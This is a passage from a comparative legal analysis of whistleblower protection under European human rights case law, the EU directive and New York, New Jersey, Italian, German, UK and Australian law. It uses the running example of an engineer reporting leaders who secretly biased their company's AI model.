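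Greimers joined in April 2019. Between March and October 2020 the company warned him several times, partly for not following instructions. On 21 September the head of internal audit set him a further deadline for three audit assessments. A week later Greimers asked the head of the management board for a personal meeting about the situation in the department, and he asked again on 16 October. He wrote that involving the head of internal audit would not help because she was responsible for the problems. The head of the management board replied that the human resources department had arranged a meeting and that he would not interfere in an ongoing procedure.

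On 30 October Greimers emailed the mayor, the mayor's deputy and the other 14 members of the supervisory board about a different subject. The company also rents housing to students, trainees and employees, and he considered its vacancy rate reprehensibly high compared with that of other municipal companies. He proposed that the supervisory board ask the management board to lower it, and attached detailed occupancy figures. He sent the mayor's copy to a general address that the mayor's staff could read. The company learned of the email on 5 November and dismissed him without notice on 16 November.

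Greimers lost in two Munich labour courts, and the Federal Labour Court and the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up his case. On 13 January 2026 a committee of three Strasbourg judges unanimously declared his complaint inadmissible because they saw no reason to depart from the findings of the Munich Labour Court of Appeal. The table below shows how the courts dealt with each criterion, and how the assessment might change if a management board had itself ordered serious wrongdoing.

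| Criterion | In Greimers' case | If the management board had ordered serious wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Other channels | He could have told the head of internal audit or the management board | The management board would not be an effective channel |
| Public interest | Low: housing was not the core business, and empty flats were not illegal | Much higher |
| Authenticity | No need to doubt figures that he said came from the responsible department | Depends on the employee's evidence |
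| Harm | Outsiders might see internal figures, and the email discredited his managers | The same kinds of harm, against a stronger public interest |
| Good faith | Doubtful: he mainly wanted to pressure and discredit his managers | Still open to attack if the employee had an earlier dispute with them |
| Sanction | Proportionate, given a grave breach of loyalty and nine earlier warning letters | Harder to justify, though genuine warnings could still count |

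Skipping the chain of command hurt Greimers under more than one criterion. It counted against him on the choice of channel, and the judges thought it also called his good faith into question. It was also the breach of loyalty for which the company dismissed him. He had written to the company's own supervisory board, so even an employee who reports only internally can lose protection by going over his superiors' heads too early.

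His role made the breach worse. The courts found that he could only have gathered the figures by using the special powers of internal audit, and that he owed a particular duty of loyalty to his department head and the management board. Someone employed to audit a company's AI models might likewise owe more loyalty than an engineer who came across suspicious training data during ordinary work.

The courts inferred his motive from the email's wording, the way he sent it and its timing soon after the dispute over deadlines. The nine warning letters supported the view that a milder sanction would not have changed his behaviour, but they had no bearing on whether his figures were right. Because the public interest was weak, there was little to weigh against the company's interests. If he had uncovered a serious crime by the management board, the same email could have led to a different result.

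Greimers also claimed that he had given his findings to his superior first and had written to the supervisory board only after his superiors did nothing. The Munich Labour Court of Appeal found that he had not proved this, and noted that he had not mentioned the vacancies when he wrote to the head of the management board. With a dated copy of a report to his superior, he would have had a much better argument that he had used the proper channels.

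### When the management board is itself accused

None of these cases involved a chief executive who had ordered wrongdoing while the board might have been innocent. In *Guja*, the Court did not expect an employee to report to a superior who already knew of the problem and seemed to have given in to pressure. Reporting to the person who gave the order makes even less sense. The engineer could also cite the risk of retaliation and the fact that the compliance officer answers to the chief executive. These are good grounds for bypassing both the chief executive and the compliance officer.

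Whether the engineer could also bypass the board of directors is less clear. The Court asks whether the worker had other effective means of stopping the wrongdoing, and a board that can dismiss the chief executive might be one. The government lost this point in *Guja* because it could not rebut the claim that the alternatives were useless, while the employee in *Greimers* lost because he could not prove that he had told his superior. The engineer would therefore need specific reasons to distrust the board, for example that the chief executive chairs it or that a director passed on an earlier complaint.

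The engineer could defend writing to the board more easily than Greimers could, because Greimers could have told the management board, while the engineer has no trustworthy manager to tell. The message should describe the actual allegation and go to the private address of one or two directors, with only the documents they need. But if one of those directors warns the chief executive, the evidence may be gone within hours. The engineer could avoid that risk by going to a competent regulator instead, and would have a reasonable argument under the Convention for doing so. Going straight to a newspaper would be much riskier, because the engineer would have to show that neither the board nor a regulator was a realistic option.

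Accused leaders can also exploit the good-faith criterion. The engineer may already have clashed with the head of post-training, perhaps by objecting to the secret training run. The company could present the clash as a personal grievance and produce warning letters to support that claim. In Greimers' case the warnings began months before the email, and the courts did not suggest that the company had invented them. Judges should give warnings much less weight when the accused person wrote them.

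### Weighing criteria and meeting conditions

Under the EU directive, a worker who meets the general conditions for protection knows that going straight to a regulator is safe. Under the Convention, by contrast, the Strasbourg judges examine each of the six criteria, without ranking them, and decide from all of them together whether the sanction was proportionate. A worker who is weak on one criterion may still win, but cannot be sure beforehand.

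The difference matters most for motive. As a German whistleblowers' group pointed out to the Court in *Halet*, the directive has no good-faith condition, so the engineer would not lose protection for holding a grudge against the head of post-training. Waserman opposed making protection depend on altruism, loyalty or a vague duty to act responsibly, because workers could not then tell in advance what the law expects of them. Four of the dissenting judges in *Halet* also wanted clearer criteria, but because they thought whistleblower status, which can release a person from criminal liability, called for strict definitions and great caution.

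The Court's case-by-case weighing can also protect workers whom a statute would miss. Guja won although Moldova had no law on whistleblowing, and Halet won although the documents he leaked showed lawful conduct. This could matter if hidden favouritism in an AI model broke no rule covered by the relevant whistleblower law. An engineer who disclosed it could still argue that the conduct was reprehensible and that the public had an interest in knowing, though the Court gives more weight to disclosures of illegal acts.

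The two systems can coexist. In *Guja* and *Halet*, the Court was deciding whether a state had protected a particular worker enough, and neither judgment forbids a state to protect workers who go straight to a regulator. The DIHK nevertheless complained that the German draft law's distrust of companies was unjustified and contrary to Strasbourg case law. A law protecting direct reports to a regulator could hardly have helped Greimers, because the company dismissed him more than a year before the directive's deadline for national legislation and he had reported something that was not illegal.

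Winning in Strasbourg also takes years. Guja waited almost five years after his dismissal for a judgment, and Halet more than eight. The Court awarded them €10,000 and €15,000 in damages, plus costs, but did not order either employer to reinstate him.

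## Statutes that require telling the employer first, and their exceptions

Some statutes require whistleblowers to tell their employer first and list the exceptions, whereas the European Court of Human Rights weighs each case individually. New York and New Jersey have such statutes for reports to public bodies. Italy has one too, although the EU directive requires member states to let whistleblowers go straight to a regulator.

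### The duty and its exceptions

Section 740(3) of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who discloses wrongdoing to a public body only if the employee first made "a good faith effort" to notify a supervisor and gave the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. The section sets no number of days, so the employee has to guess how long is reasonable. The requirement had no exceptions until January 2022 and now has five.

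New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act requires an employee to give a supervisor "written notice" and then allow the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. An oral report is not enough, and the written notice may go to a supervisor who is involved in the wrongdoing. The act has two exceptions.

Italy's Legislative Decree 24/2023 implements the EU directive. Article 6 lets a worker report externally, normally to the national anti-corruption authority, if at least one of four conditions holds when the worker files the report. Under Article 16, the worker is protected only if the report follows these rules.

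| Exception | What the worker needs | Is it enough that the leaders ordered it? |
|---|---|---|
| New York: danger to public health or safety | An imminent and serious danger | No |
| New York: lost evidence | Reasonable belief that telling the supervisor would lead to destruction of evidence or other concealment | Not alone, but it helps |
| New York: danger to a minor | Conduct that could reasonably be expected to endanger a minor's welfare | No |
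| New York: physical harm | Reasonable belief that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone | No |
| New York: the supervisor knows | Reasonable belief that the supervisor knows and will not correct the problem | Usually |
| New Jersey: a supervisor knows | Reasonable certainty that one or more supervisors know | Yes |
| New Jersey: physical harm | Reasonable fear of physical harm, in an emergency | No |
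| Italy: no proper channel | An internal channel that is not compulsory, not active or not compliant with the decree | No, but their control over the channel may be |
| Italy: failed internal report | An earlier internal report that the company did not follow up | No |
| Italy: internal report would fail | Well-founded reasons to expect ineffective follow-up or a risk of retaliation | Usually |
| Italy: danger to the public | Well-founded reasons to believe the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest | No |

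New York's first exception is worded more strictly than the others. It applies where "there is" an imminent and serious danger and does not mention the employee's belief, so an employee who is honestly mistaken about the danger could lose protection.

### When the boss gave the order

New Jersey's law gives the clearest answer. Whoever ordered the wrongdoing knows about it, and under the act that knowledge is enough, whether or not that person would correct the wrongdoing. The engineer, who has read the written instructions, could be reasonably certain of that knowledge from the first day. However, the sentence containing both exceptions ends with a proviso about emergencies. The proviso most naturally limits only the exception for physical harm, but an employer could argue that it limits both, and a model that flatters its makers would be hard to call an emergency. The engineer would need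 a New Jersey lawyer's advice on that point before skipping the notice.

New York also requires the employee to believe that the supervisor "will not correct" the practice. This prediction is usually safe, because people rarely abandon a scheme they started and benefit from just because a subordinate mentions it. The company's best reply would be that the chief executive had not realised the training was unlawful and would have stopped it on legal advice. That reply would be hard to believe if the instructions told staff to hide the bias from users, because a chief executive who orders secrecy probably expects objections.

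Italy's decree does not mention guilty leaders, so the worker has to explain why their guilt suggests that an internal report would fail or lead to retaliation. The engineer can do so easily because the compliance officer who would receive the report answers to the chief executive. It would be harder at a company that had hired an outside firm to run its channel and let that firm report to independent directors.

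The engineer might be able to report externally without predicting anything. Article 4 of the decree requires the person or office running the internal channel to be autonomous, and Article 6 allows an external report when the channel does not comply. A compliance officer whom the chief executive can direct is arguably not autonomous. A court might disagree if, for instance, the officer had a protected budget and a written guarantee of independence, so the engineer would do better to rely on the risk of retaliation as well.

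In Italy, reporting internally first could weaken the engineer's position. If the compliance officer ran a sham inquiry and closed the case, the company would argue that it had followed up the report. Read literally, the condition about ineffective follow-up applies to an internal report that the worker has not yet made. A sensible judge would probably not penalize the engineer for trying, and the risk of retaliation would remain a separate ground for reporting externally. But the engineer would still have to argue about the quality of an investigation that the accused had controlled.

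### Expected destruction of evidence

Of the three laws, only New York's expressly covers lost evidence. The employee must believe that telling the supervisor *would* lead to destruction or concealment, not just that it might. Deleted records from an earlier training run would be good grounds for that belief, as would a message telling staff to keep the instructions off the company's normal systems. The fact that the chief executive could delete files is weaker grounds, because most chief executives can do that.

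At an AI developer, correction and concealment can look the same. Suppose the engineer tells the head of post-training, who has the model retrained within a week to remove the bias and deletes the old version. The company could say that the employer-first rule worked, since it had the chance to correct the practice and took it. But nobody outside would learn that users had received slanted advice for months, and the engineer would have lost the best proof. New York's exception covers "other concealment" as well as destruction, so the engineer could argue that it is meant for quiet repairs like this one.

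New Jersey has no exception for workers who fear that their employer will destroy evidence. A worker who is certain that a supervisor knows about the wrongdoing need not give notice anyway, but one who only suspects that the leaders are involved must send them a written warning, even when they seem likely to destroy the evidence. In Italy, a worker can use the same fear to show that the company would not follow up a report effectively.

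### How far up "supervisor" reaches

Both American laws define a supervisor broadly, as anyone in the employer's organisation with authority to direct the employee's work or to correct the violation. In New York, the authority to correct the violation must be managerial. New Jersey also includes anyone the employer has named as a contact in its required staff notice about the act. A supervisor can therefore be the engineer's immediate manager, the head of post-training or the chief executive.

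A company whose chief executive is guilty might point to an innocent supervisor, saying that the engineer's team leader knew nothing or that the general counsel could have stopped the training. This argument should fail in New Jersey, where it is enough that "one or more" supervisors know. New York's text is less clear because it refers to "the supervisor". On one reading, that means the person the employee would otherwise have told. Since the employee can satisfy the duty by telling any one supervisor, it should be enough that this person already knows. The company would answer that the duty exists to give the *employer* an opportunity to correct the problem, and that a guilty executive's knowledge gives the company no such opportunity while honest managers are unaware of the problem.

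The first reading fits the words better, and under the second, employees would have to look for an honest manager. But the engineer could strengthen the case by also relying on the evidence exception, because a team leader who received the report would probably take it to the head of post-training, who could then delete the instructions.

The board of directors is a harder case because it can dismiss the chief executive but acts as a group, and an outside director usually has no individual authority to manage the company. Such a director probably falls outside New York's definition of "supervisor", while a chair who also works as an executive probably falls within it. This helps the engineer answer the argument that they should have told an innocent board first. But an engineer who writes to one outside director and then goes to a regulator may not have notified a "supervisor", and would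 still need an exception.

New York's duty to notify applies only when the employee discloses something to a public body. Section 740 separately protects employees who give information to a public body that is already investigating the practice, and those who object to the practice or refuse to take part. If a regulator had already opened an inquiry, the engineer could answer its questions without first telling a supervisor.

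### A worker with less evidence

Most employees will not have the written instructions. Suppose a second engineer has noticed that the model consistently plays down criticism of the chief executive, but does not know whether anyone ordered it. In New Jersey, this engineer must give written notice because they cannot be reasonably certain that a supervisor knows. In New York, the engineer would need something beyond the pattern, such as a manager's refusal to discuss it, to support a belief that the supervisor knows. Telling a supervisor about the pattern as a possible fault would probably satisfy the duty to notify, but it would also alert anyone who had planned it.

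Italy's decree suits this engineer better because the engineer need not prove who gave the order. Well-founded reasons to expect retaliation or a poor investigation can come from how the channel is set up and how the company treated earlier reporters. Workers with strong evidence are in a similar legal position under all three laws. The differences mostly affect workers who are still unsure, and who may have the most to gain from asking a regulator to look.

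### Employer-first rules inside the EU

The European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024) assessed the laws of the member states that by 17 December 2023 had declared their legislation complete. It found that "several" of them wrongly required workers to report internally first, or allowed direct external reports only in specific circumstances. Italy's Article 6 fits the second description, though the Commission named no countries in that finding. The assessment compared legal texts and did not examine how the laws worked in practice, because many had only just come into force.

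An Italian engineer would have to rely on the decree, but Italian judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. The condition about ineffective follow-up or retaliation is broad enough to allow that interpretation.

The Commission also found that several states had left out Article 15's examples of when a worker may go public directly, such as when evidence could be destroyed. If a national law keeps the general test but drops the examples, a worker can still argue that a report to the authority had little chance of success, but must persuade a judge of a point the directive had already settled. A few states had also incorrectly defined the danger to the public interest or the risk of retaliation.

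Other faults in national laws make choosing the wrong channel riskier for workers. About half of the member states had incorrectly implemented the rules on passing misdirected reports to the right authority. Some laws did not cover reports of attempts to conceal a breach. Some required the worker to prove that the report was lawful before the burden of proof shifted to the employer. In a country with an employer-first rule, a dismissed worker could therefore have to prove that an exception applied before the employer had to explain the dismissal.

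Two studies from 2026 show that the problem persisted. The Government Accountability Project, an American group that represents whistleblowers, assessed all 27 member states in *Raising the Floor*, which it prepared for the Whistleblowing International Network. Its researchers compared the laws in force on 31 December 2025 with 20 standards, and gave each country one point for substantial compliance, half a point for partial compliance and nothing for non-compliance. They also rated parts of some standards separately. The ratings most relevant to guilty leaders were:

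| What the researchers looked for | Substantial | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice between internal and external reports | 18 | 1 | 8 |
| Protection for going public under the directive's conditions | 22 | 3 | 2 |
| Independent channels without conflicts of interest | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Protection for reports made as part of the job | 2 | 4 | 21 |

Eight countries thus still failed on free choice four years after the directive's deadline. This is more serious because only nine countries clearly required internal channels to be independent, and without that independence a worker who must report internally has less hope of an honest hearing. The study warns that badly run channels could become "traps" that tell corrupt organisations what evidence exists against them. It assessed the design of laws and did not count cases in which this had happened.

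The last row matters to people whose work includes finding problems. The study found that in most countries, the law protects what they report as part of their job only if they use the prescribed channels. An AI auditor who reports a hidden bias to the head of post-training in a routine memo may have no whistleblower protection for the memo, even though writing it was the auditor's job.

Whistleblowing Monitor lists the study alongside Transparency International's *How Effective is Whistleblower Protection in the EU*, and reports that both found serious flaws in every member state. The two studies are not fully independent, because Transparency International's national branches reviewed the Government Accountability Project's assessments of six countries. Both organisations also campaign for stronger laws. Still, the count of eight countries is consistent with the Commission's "several",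 and the Commission had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

### Germany's preference for internal reports

Germany's whistleblower act, the *Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz* of 2023, comes close to the directive's compromise. Section 7 lets workers choose between an internal and an external reporting office, though they "should" prefer the internal one where the company can deal with the breach effectively and they do not fear retaliation. A worker who ignores this advice is still protected by the act. Employers should offer incentives to report internally first, but must not restrict external reports or make them harder. They therefore cannot require internal reports by a simple instruction, an approach the German employers' confederation had defended.

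Lawmakers wanted a clearer rule because workers who reported a breach to an outside authority still ran a considerable risk under the Strasbourg court's vague criteria, according to the act's official reasoning in a bill before the Bundestag, the German parliament. But in September 2023 the German group Whistleblower-Netzwerk sent the Commission twelve complaints that the act breached the directive (*12 Beschwerden gegen die Bundesrepublik Deutschland wegen Verstößen gegen die Hinweisgeberschutz-Richtlinie*, 2023).

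The Government Accountability Project gave Germany 10 points out of 20, the lowest score in the EU. It attributed this mainly to weak rules on the burden of proof and remedies, not to a lack of reporting channels. The study lists outside reviewers for 15 countries but not for Germany, so the exact ranking is somewhat uncertain. The explanation is still plausible, because the right to choose a regulator protects workers less if they cannot win in court after being dismissed.

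### The rulings behind the German debate

In April 2026, Whistleblowing Monitor listed a German ruling "limiting external report protection" as a cause for concern. The one-line entry gives neither the court nor the case number. The best-known recent judgment, *2 AZR 51/25* (2025) from Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), does not match the entry because it concerned an internal report, and the deciding question was whether that report had caused the dismissal.

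The claimant was a salesman in the first months of his job, selling medicines to pharmacies. On 5 September 2023 he saw his manager sign on a tablet in place of a pharmacist, whose consent the company needed to contact him for marketing. That evening the manager asked the personnel department to prepare the salesman's dismissal. The salesman reported the signature internally on 8 September, and the company dismissed him on 27 September. He argued that the manager had known a report was coming and had acted to pre-empt it.

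The Bundesarbeitsgericht assumed in his favour that he had used the right channel and that the act covered the false signature. He still lost, because the act prohibits retaliation for a report and the company had proved that it did not dismiss him for his report. Knowing about a breach and being likely to report it was not enough for protection. The judges considered the directive so clear on this point that they did not refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

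Although the report was internal, the reasoning applies equally to external reports, and it benefits a guilty manager who retaliates before the worker reports. The directive's text supports the judges' reading, because it defines retaliation as harm "prompted by" a report. The Government Accountability Project, however, argues that the directive's structure implies protection for preparing a report, including gathering evidence and seeking advice, and it criticises national laws that protect workers only from the moment they report. For the engineer, the judgment is a reason to file a dated report with a regulator before questioning the head of post-training about the instructions.

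Under the German court's ruling, a worker can shift the burden of proof on causation by asserting that the report led to the harm, without giving details. But the worker still has to prove the other conditions for protection, so the choice of recipient is important, as two lower-court cases illustrate.

*Whistleblower* (2026), an article in the German employment law journal Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht, describes a January 2025 judgment of the regional labour court in Düsseldorf. A security specialist in a city's immigration office and two colleagues had emailed many human rights and migrants' organisations, accusing the city of racism and abuse of power. The city dismissed the specialist without notice, and the court upheld the dismissal. The whistleblower act did not apply because he had used neither an internal nor an external reporting office and had not argued that he met one of the exceptions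 for going public. The court therefore applied the older duty of loyalty, under which employees must normally raise even criminal conduct inside the organisation first, if they can reasonably be expected to do so.

This judgment limited protection for telling outsiders, but the outsiders were campaign groups, not an authority. The court also thought the email was distorted and meant to pressure the city into giving the man his old post back. The judgment matters to the engineer because the employer-first rule survives in Germany outside the act. According to the German law firm Heuking (2026), the labour court in Hamm also refused to apply the act to allegations that a worker had made only in a personnel meeting. A worker who raises a concern informally, as most people do, may therefore have to rely on the older rule.

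The second case did involve a report to an authority, but the worker won. In *Wirksamkeit betriebsbedingter Kündigung bei Wegfall des Beschäftigungsbedarfs* (22 April 2026), the regional labour court in Nuremberg (LArbG Nürnberg) upheld a ruling that a clinic operator had wrongly dismissed its administrative head. In September 2023 he had reported the organisation's commercial director to the trustees of the related foundation. By his account, the chair of the trustees told the director about the report in early October, and within weeks the director ordered an inquiry into who had passed on data. The employer said the chair had described the report as anonymous, but the administrator replied that the director knew his writing style.

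In January 2024 he went to the external reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice. In April the office told him that punishable breaches seemed possible and that it would continue to investigate. The employer dismissed him in May, saying it was reorganising the clinic's management. Prosecutors later opened a criminal investigation, and the employer denied that the director had committed any offence.

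The administrator argued that the dismissal was retaliation, while the employer argued that his report did not qualify for protection because he had carelessly given false information. According to the headnotes to the decision, the regional labour court in Nuremberg (LArbG Nürnberg) decided the case under ordinary dismissal law, finding that the employer had not shown that the administrator's job had disappeared. He kept his post because German law requires employers to justify such dismissals. The salesman was still in his first six months, so he did not have that protection and had to rely on the whistleblower act alone.

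## The case for wider access to the press and the public

The laws discussed so far make it easier to go to a regulator than to a newspaper. Some broadcasters, journalists and AI company staff want to narrow that gap. A regulator may have no power over the conduct, and even a regulator with that power will usually investigate in private while customers keep using the product. If the company's leaders are implicated, nobody with authority there is likely to warn customers either.

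### Why some want a protected route to the public

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, argued for such a route in its April 2026 response to the European Commission's evaluation of the whistleblower directive. EBU (2026) thinks that the directive does too little for people who go straight to the media, and that uncertainty about the conditions for protection discourages sources. It also objects that protection varies with national law, which leaves sources exposed where free-speech rules are weak.

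The EBU's summary of its position is wrong to criticise "requirements to exhaust internal reporting channels or to prove imminent public danger", because Article 15 requires neither an internal report nor proof of danger. The EBU's point about uncertainty is stronger, since it is unclear how far the guilt of company leaders helps a worker qualify under Article 15.

In a joint statement on the Commission's 2018 draft, the EBU, the European Federation of Journalists and News Media Europe, which represents news publishers, made a broader argument that the public has a right to know about some wrongdoing whether or not reporting channels exist. On this view, even an excellent regulator would not be enough, because the public is owed the information however quickly the problem is fixed. In the running example, a regulator might get the company to retrain the model without any announcement, and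 customers who had followed the model's slanted business advice would never learn that they should reconsider those decisions.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They argued that companies had only weak duties to share safety information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They considered ordinary whistleblower laws insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They also objected that confidentiality agreements barred staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

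The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns openly as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They also wanted a verifiably anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Finally, they asked companies to promise not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

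This request is fairly moderate, since the signatories accepted that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Until such a process exists, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. The engineer's company does not have one, because its only channel is a compliance officer who answers to the chief executive. But the letter asked for voluntary promises, and in the engineer's case the executives who gave the order would decide whether the company kept them.

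Publicity can protect whistleblowers when the law offers little protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. The company backed down in the face of media coverage. A less newsworthy employee might not have had the same result. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who campaign for stronger protection, favour a bill before the US Congress that would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody has broken a law. The bill would address the signatories' complaint about subject matter, but workers would still need to know who may receive their reports. California's SB 53 has no provision for going public.

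### The UK's three conditions

British law protects disclosures to the press on wider grounds than the EU directive but leaves more to the judgment of a tribunal. The *Employment Rights Act 1996, Part IVA* (1996) covers information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to health or safety, and the deliberate concealment of any of these.

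A worker who tells the employer has no further test to meet. Section 43F sets a higher standard for a report to a prescribed person, usually a regulator that the government has named for particular subjects. The worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within those subjects and that the information and any allegation in it are substantially true, but does not have to tell the employer first.

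The higher standard matters most to workers with incomplete evidence. The second engineer, who has seen no instructions, could with some confidence give a regulator a set of the model's answers. Adding that the chief executive ordered the bias would be risky, because the engineer has little basis for believing that the allegation is substantially true.

Section 43G covers other recipients, including journalists. The worker must again believe on reasonable grounds that the information and allegations are substantially true, and must not act for personal gain, which would rule out selling the story. The worker must also meet one of three conditions:

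- The worker reasonably believes that the employer will subject them to a detriment if they report to the employer or to a prescribed regulator.
- The government has prescribed no regulator for the subject, and the worker reasonably believes that telling the employer is likely to lead to the concealment or destruction of evidence.
- The worker has already given substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed regulator.

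The condition about detriment is the most useful to someone whose leaders are guilty. Read literally, the word "or" means that fear of punishment for an internal report is enough, even if a regulator would keep the worker's name secret. The engineer has good reason for that fear. Article 15, on the most natural reading, instead concerns what would happen after a report to the authority. But the British condition is stricter in another way, because the worker must believe that the employer *will* retaliate, whereas the directive refers to a risk.

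The evidence condition applies only if the government has not prescribed a regulator for the matter. This is a question of fact, and the section makes no allowance for a worker's honest mistake about it. Suppose the engineer assumed that no regulator covered manipulated AI models, and a tribunal later decided that the bias was a consumer protection matter with a prescribed regulator. The engineer would not meet the condition, however likely the leaders were to delete the training instructions. Parliament apparently assumed that a worker who has a regulator to go to can take the evidence there.

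An earlier report to the employer can be enough under the remaining condition. If the engineer had told the compliance officer and nothing had happened, section 43G could protect an approach to a newspaper without any report to a regulator, but Article 15's condition about failed reports would not. The British act sets no waiting period, but the tribunal must consider what the recipient of the earlier report did, or could reasonably be expected to have done. If that report was internal, the tribunal must also consider whether the worker followed the employer's procedure. The company could therefore cite even a sham investigation in its defence.

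The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances, whichever condition the worker relies on. The tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the wrongdoing is, whether it is continuing, and whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to someone else. Customer records in the training data could count against the engineer. The company would also ask why the engineer had not gone to a regulator, and meeting one of the three conditions would not be a complete answer.

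Section 43H removes the three conditions when the wrongdoing is "of an exceptionally serious nature". The worker must still reasonably believe the information is true and not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must still be reasonable. The wrongdoing must actually be exceptionally serious, so a worker who sincerely overestimates its seriousness risks losing protection. Slanted business advice would probably not qualify, but a model that secretly served its maker's chief executive while government departments relied on it would be more likely to.

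The act also voids any agreement to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. This addresses part of the AI employees' complaint about confidentiality agreements, though only for disclosures that meet the act's other conditions. The act does not protect a worker who commits a crime by making the disclosure.

Sections 43F, 43G and 43H were last amended in 2013, according to the official text of June 2024. The online text of *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 43G* (1996) includes changes in force up to 11 January 2025, so a worker relying on it in late 2026 should check for later ones.

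### A civil servant who went to the BBC

Josie Stewart worked for the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and volunteered in its crisis centre during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Another official, Raphael Marshall, later told a parliamentary committee that the evacuation had been chaotic, and ministers publicly rejected his account. According to a preliminary ruling by the Employment Tribunal (2023), Stewart gave BBC Newsnight an anonymous interview on 7 December 2021 to corroborate his evidence.

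In January 2022 she also sent the BBC's journalist images of two emails classified as "Official Sensitive". The journalist was investigating whether the government had put animals ahead of people in the evacuation. On 27 January the journalist tweeted images of the emails that accidentally identified Stewart. The FCDO suspended her five days later and revoked her security clearances the following week. Her employment ended in September because the FCDO said it had no role for her without clearance.

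Stewart had not reported to her employer, so she relied on section 43G or 43H. The FCDO denied that she had reasonably feared a detriment or the loss of evidence, and argued that she should have raised the matter internally. She won part of her case in February 2025. *Ex-FCDO official wins 'landmark' whistleblowing case* (Markson, 2025) quotes the tribunal's view that it was reasonable to go to the national public service broadcaster when the allegations were already public and ministers were disputing them.

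The Lefevre HR and Employment Law podcast explains that the protection covered the interview but not the emails. Hall, in *Afghanistan evacuation whistleblower wins unfair dismissal case against FCDO*, reports that Stewart won her claim over the withdrawal of her clearance but lost the one over her suspension. The tribunal also rejected her claim that the disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal, but it found the dismissal unfair on ordinary grounds because the FCDO had never engaged with her argument that she was a whistleblower.

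The judgment would help the engineer most if the company's leaders had publicly denied the truth. If a colleague had already alleged that the model was biased, and the chief executive had told customers this was nonsense, the engineer could argue that only a public answer would correct the record. Someone revealing the bias for the first time would have a weaker argument, because Stewart was confirming a story that was already public. Other tribunals do not have to follow the decision either.

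A worker who goes public must also expect the employer to respond. Mr Jesudason, a consultant surgeon at a children's hospital in Liverpool, made allegations about his department to his employer, regulators and others, including the media, between 2009 and 2014. Old Square Chambers' *Court of Appeal considers causation and the reach of s.43G* (2020) recounts that he lost his whistleblowing claims at two levels and then in the Court of Appeal. Fuller and Larter (2020) explain in *Whistleblowing* that the hospital trust had made a damaging false statement about him to third parties while trying to set the record straight, and that the court did not hold the trust liable. An AI developer could similarly tell reporters that an engineer who went public had misunderstood the training data. Even if that was false, the engineer might have no whistleblowing claim over the statement.

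### Australia's 90-day wait

Australian law protects a company whistleblower's disclosure to the press only if the whistleblower has first reported to a regulator. Section 1317AAD in AustLII's *Corporations Act 2001* (2001), a free online copy of the statute, provides two routes to this protection, and neither depends on whether the company's leaders are guilty.

A worker can make an ordinary public interest disclosure only if at least 90 days have passed since they made a protected report to a regulator. They must have no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone is acting or has acted on the report, and must have reasonable grounds to believe that a further disclosure is in the public interest. After the 90 days, they must also notify the regulator in writing, identifying the earlier report and stating that they intend to disclose.

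An engineer who reported on 1 February 2027 could send this notice once the 90 days had passed on 2 May, and could call a journalist the same day because the section sets no further wait. That is about as fast as the EU directive's three-month period and much faster than its six-month one. The notice goes to the regulator, not the company, so it need not warn the leaders. The requirement about action is harder to predict. A slow investigation may still count as action, but an engineer who hears nothing from the regulator has little reason to believe that it is acting.

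Reporting to the wrong regulator can defeat the whole plan. According to Mallesons' *Statutory review of Australia's whistleblower laws* (2026), written by a law firm that advises companies, the corporate regime protects reports to only two regulators, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority. The government can add others but has not. A report to the competition and consumer regulator would therefore not start the 90 days, even if that regulator were best placed to investigate a model that misleads its users. An internal report would not start them either.

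The emergency route has no waiting period and does not require the regulator to have failed. The worker must still have reported to a regulator and must notify it in writing before going further. The worker must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the information concerns a substantial and imminent danger to health, safety or the natural environment. Biased business advice would not meet that test, but a biased model advising hospital staff on treatment might. In that case, the engineer could report, give notice and contact a journalist within a day.

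Both routes allow disclosure only to journalists and members of a federal, state or territory parliament. The journalist must work professionally for a newspaper, magazine or broadcaster, or for a similar online service that is commercial or belongs to a national broadcaster. Posting on social media does not qualify, and disclosure to a journalist at a non-profit news site might not. The worker may disclose only what is necessary to inform the recipient.

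The Australian Treasury (2026) consulted on these laws from 2 June to 29 July 2026. Treasury asked in its paper whether reports to more regulators should qualify for protection and whether the law should protect preparatory acts such as copying documents. Mallesons notes that Treasury did not advocate any particular reform in the paper.

The table compares the conditions for going public in the three systems.

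| | EU: Article 15 | UK: sections 43G and 43H | Australia: section 1317AAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier report | To an authority, but only if the worker relies on its failure to act | One of three alternatives, and an internal report can be enough; not needed for an exceptionally serious failure | Always, to one of two regulators |
| Waiting period | Three months after a report, or six in justified cases | None fixed | 90 days, or none in an emergency |
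| Fear of retaliation | Counts if it would follow a report to the authority | Counts if it would follow a report to the employer or regulator | Does not count |
| Fear for evidence | Can show that a report to the authority would probably fail | Counts only if there is no prescribed regulator | Does not count |
| Urgent or very serious cases | Imminent or manifest danger to the public interest | Exceptionally serious failure | Substantial and imminent danger to health, safety or the environment |
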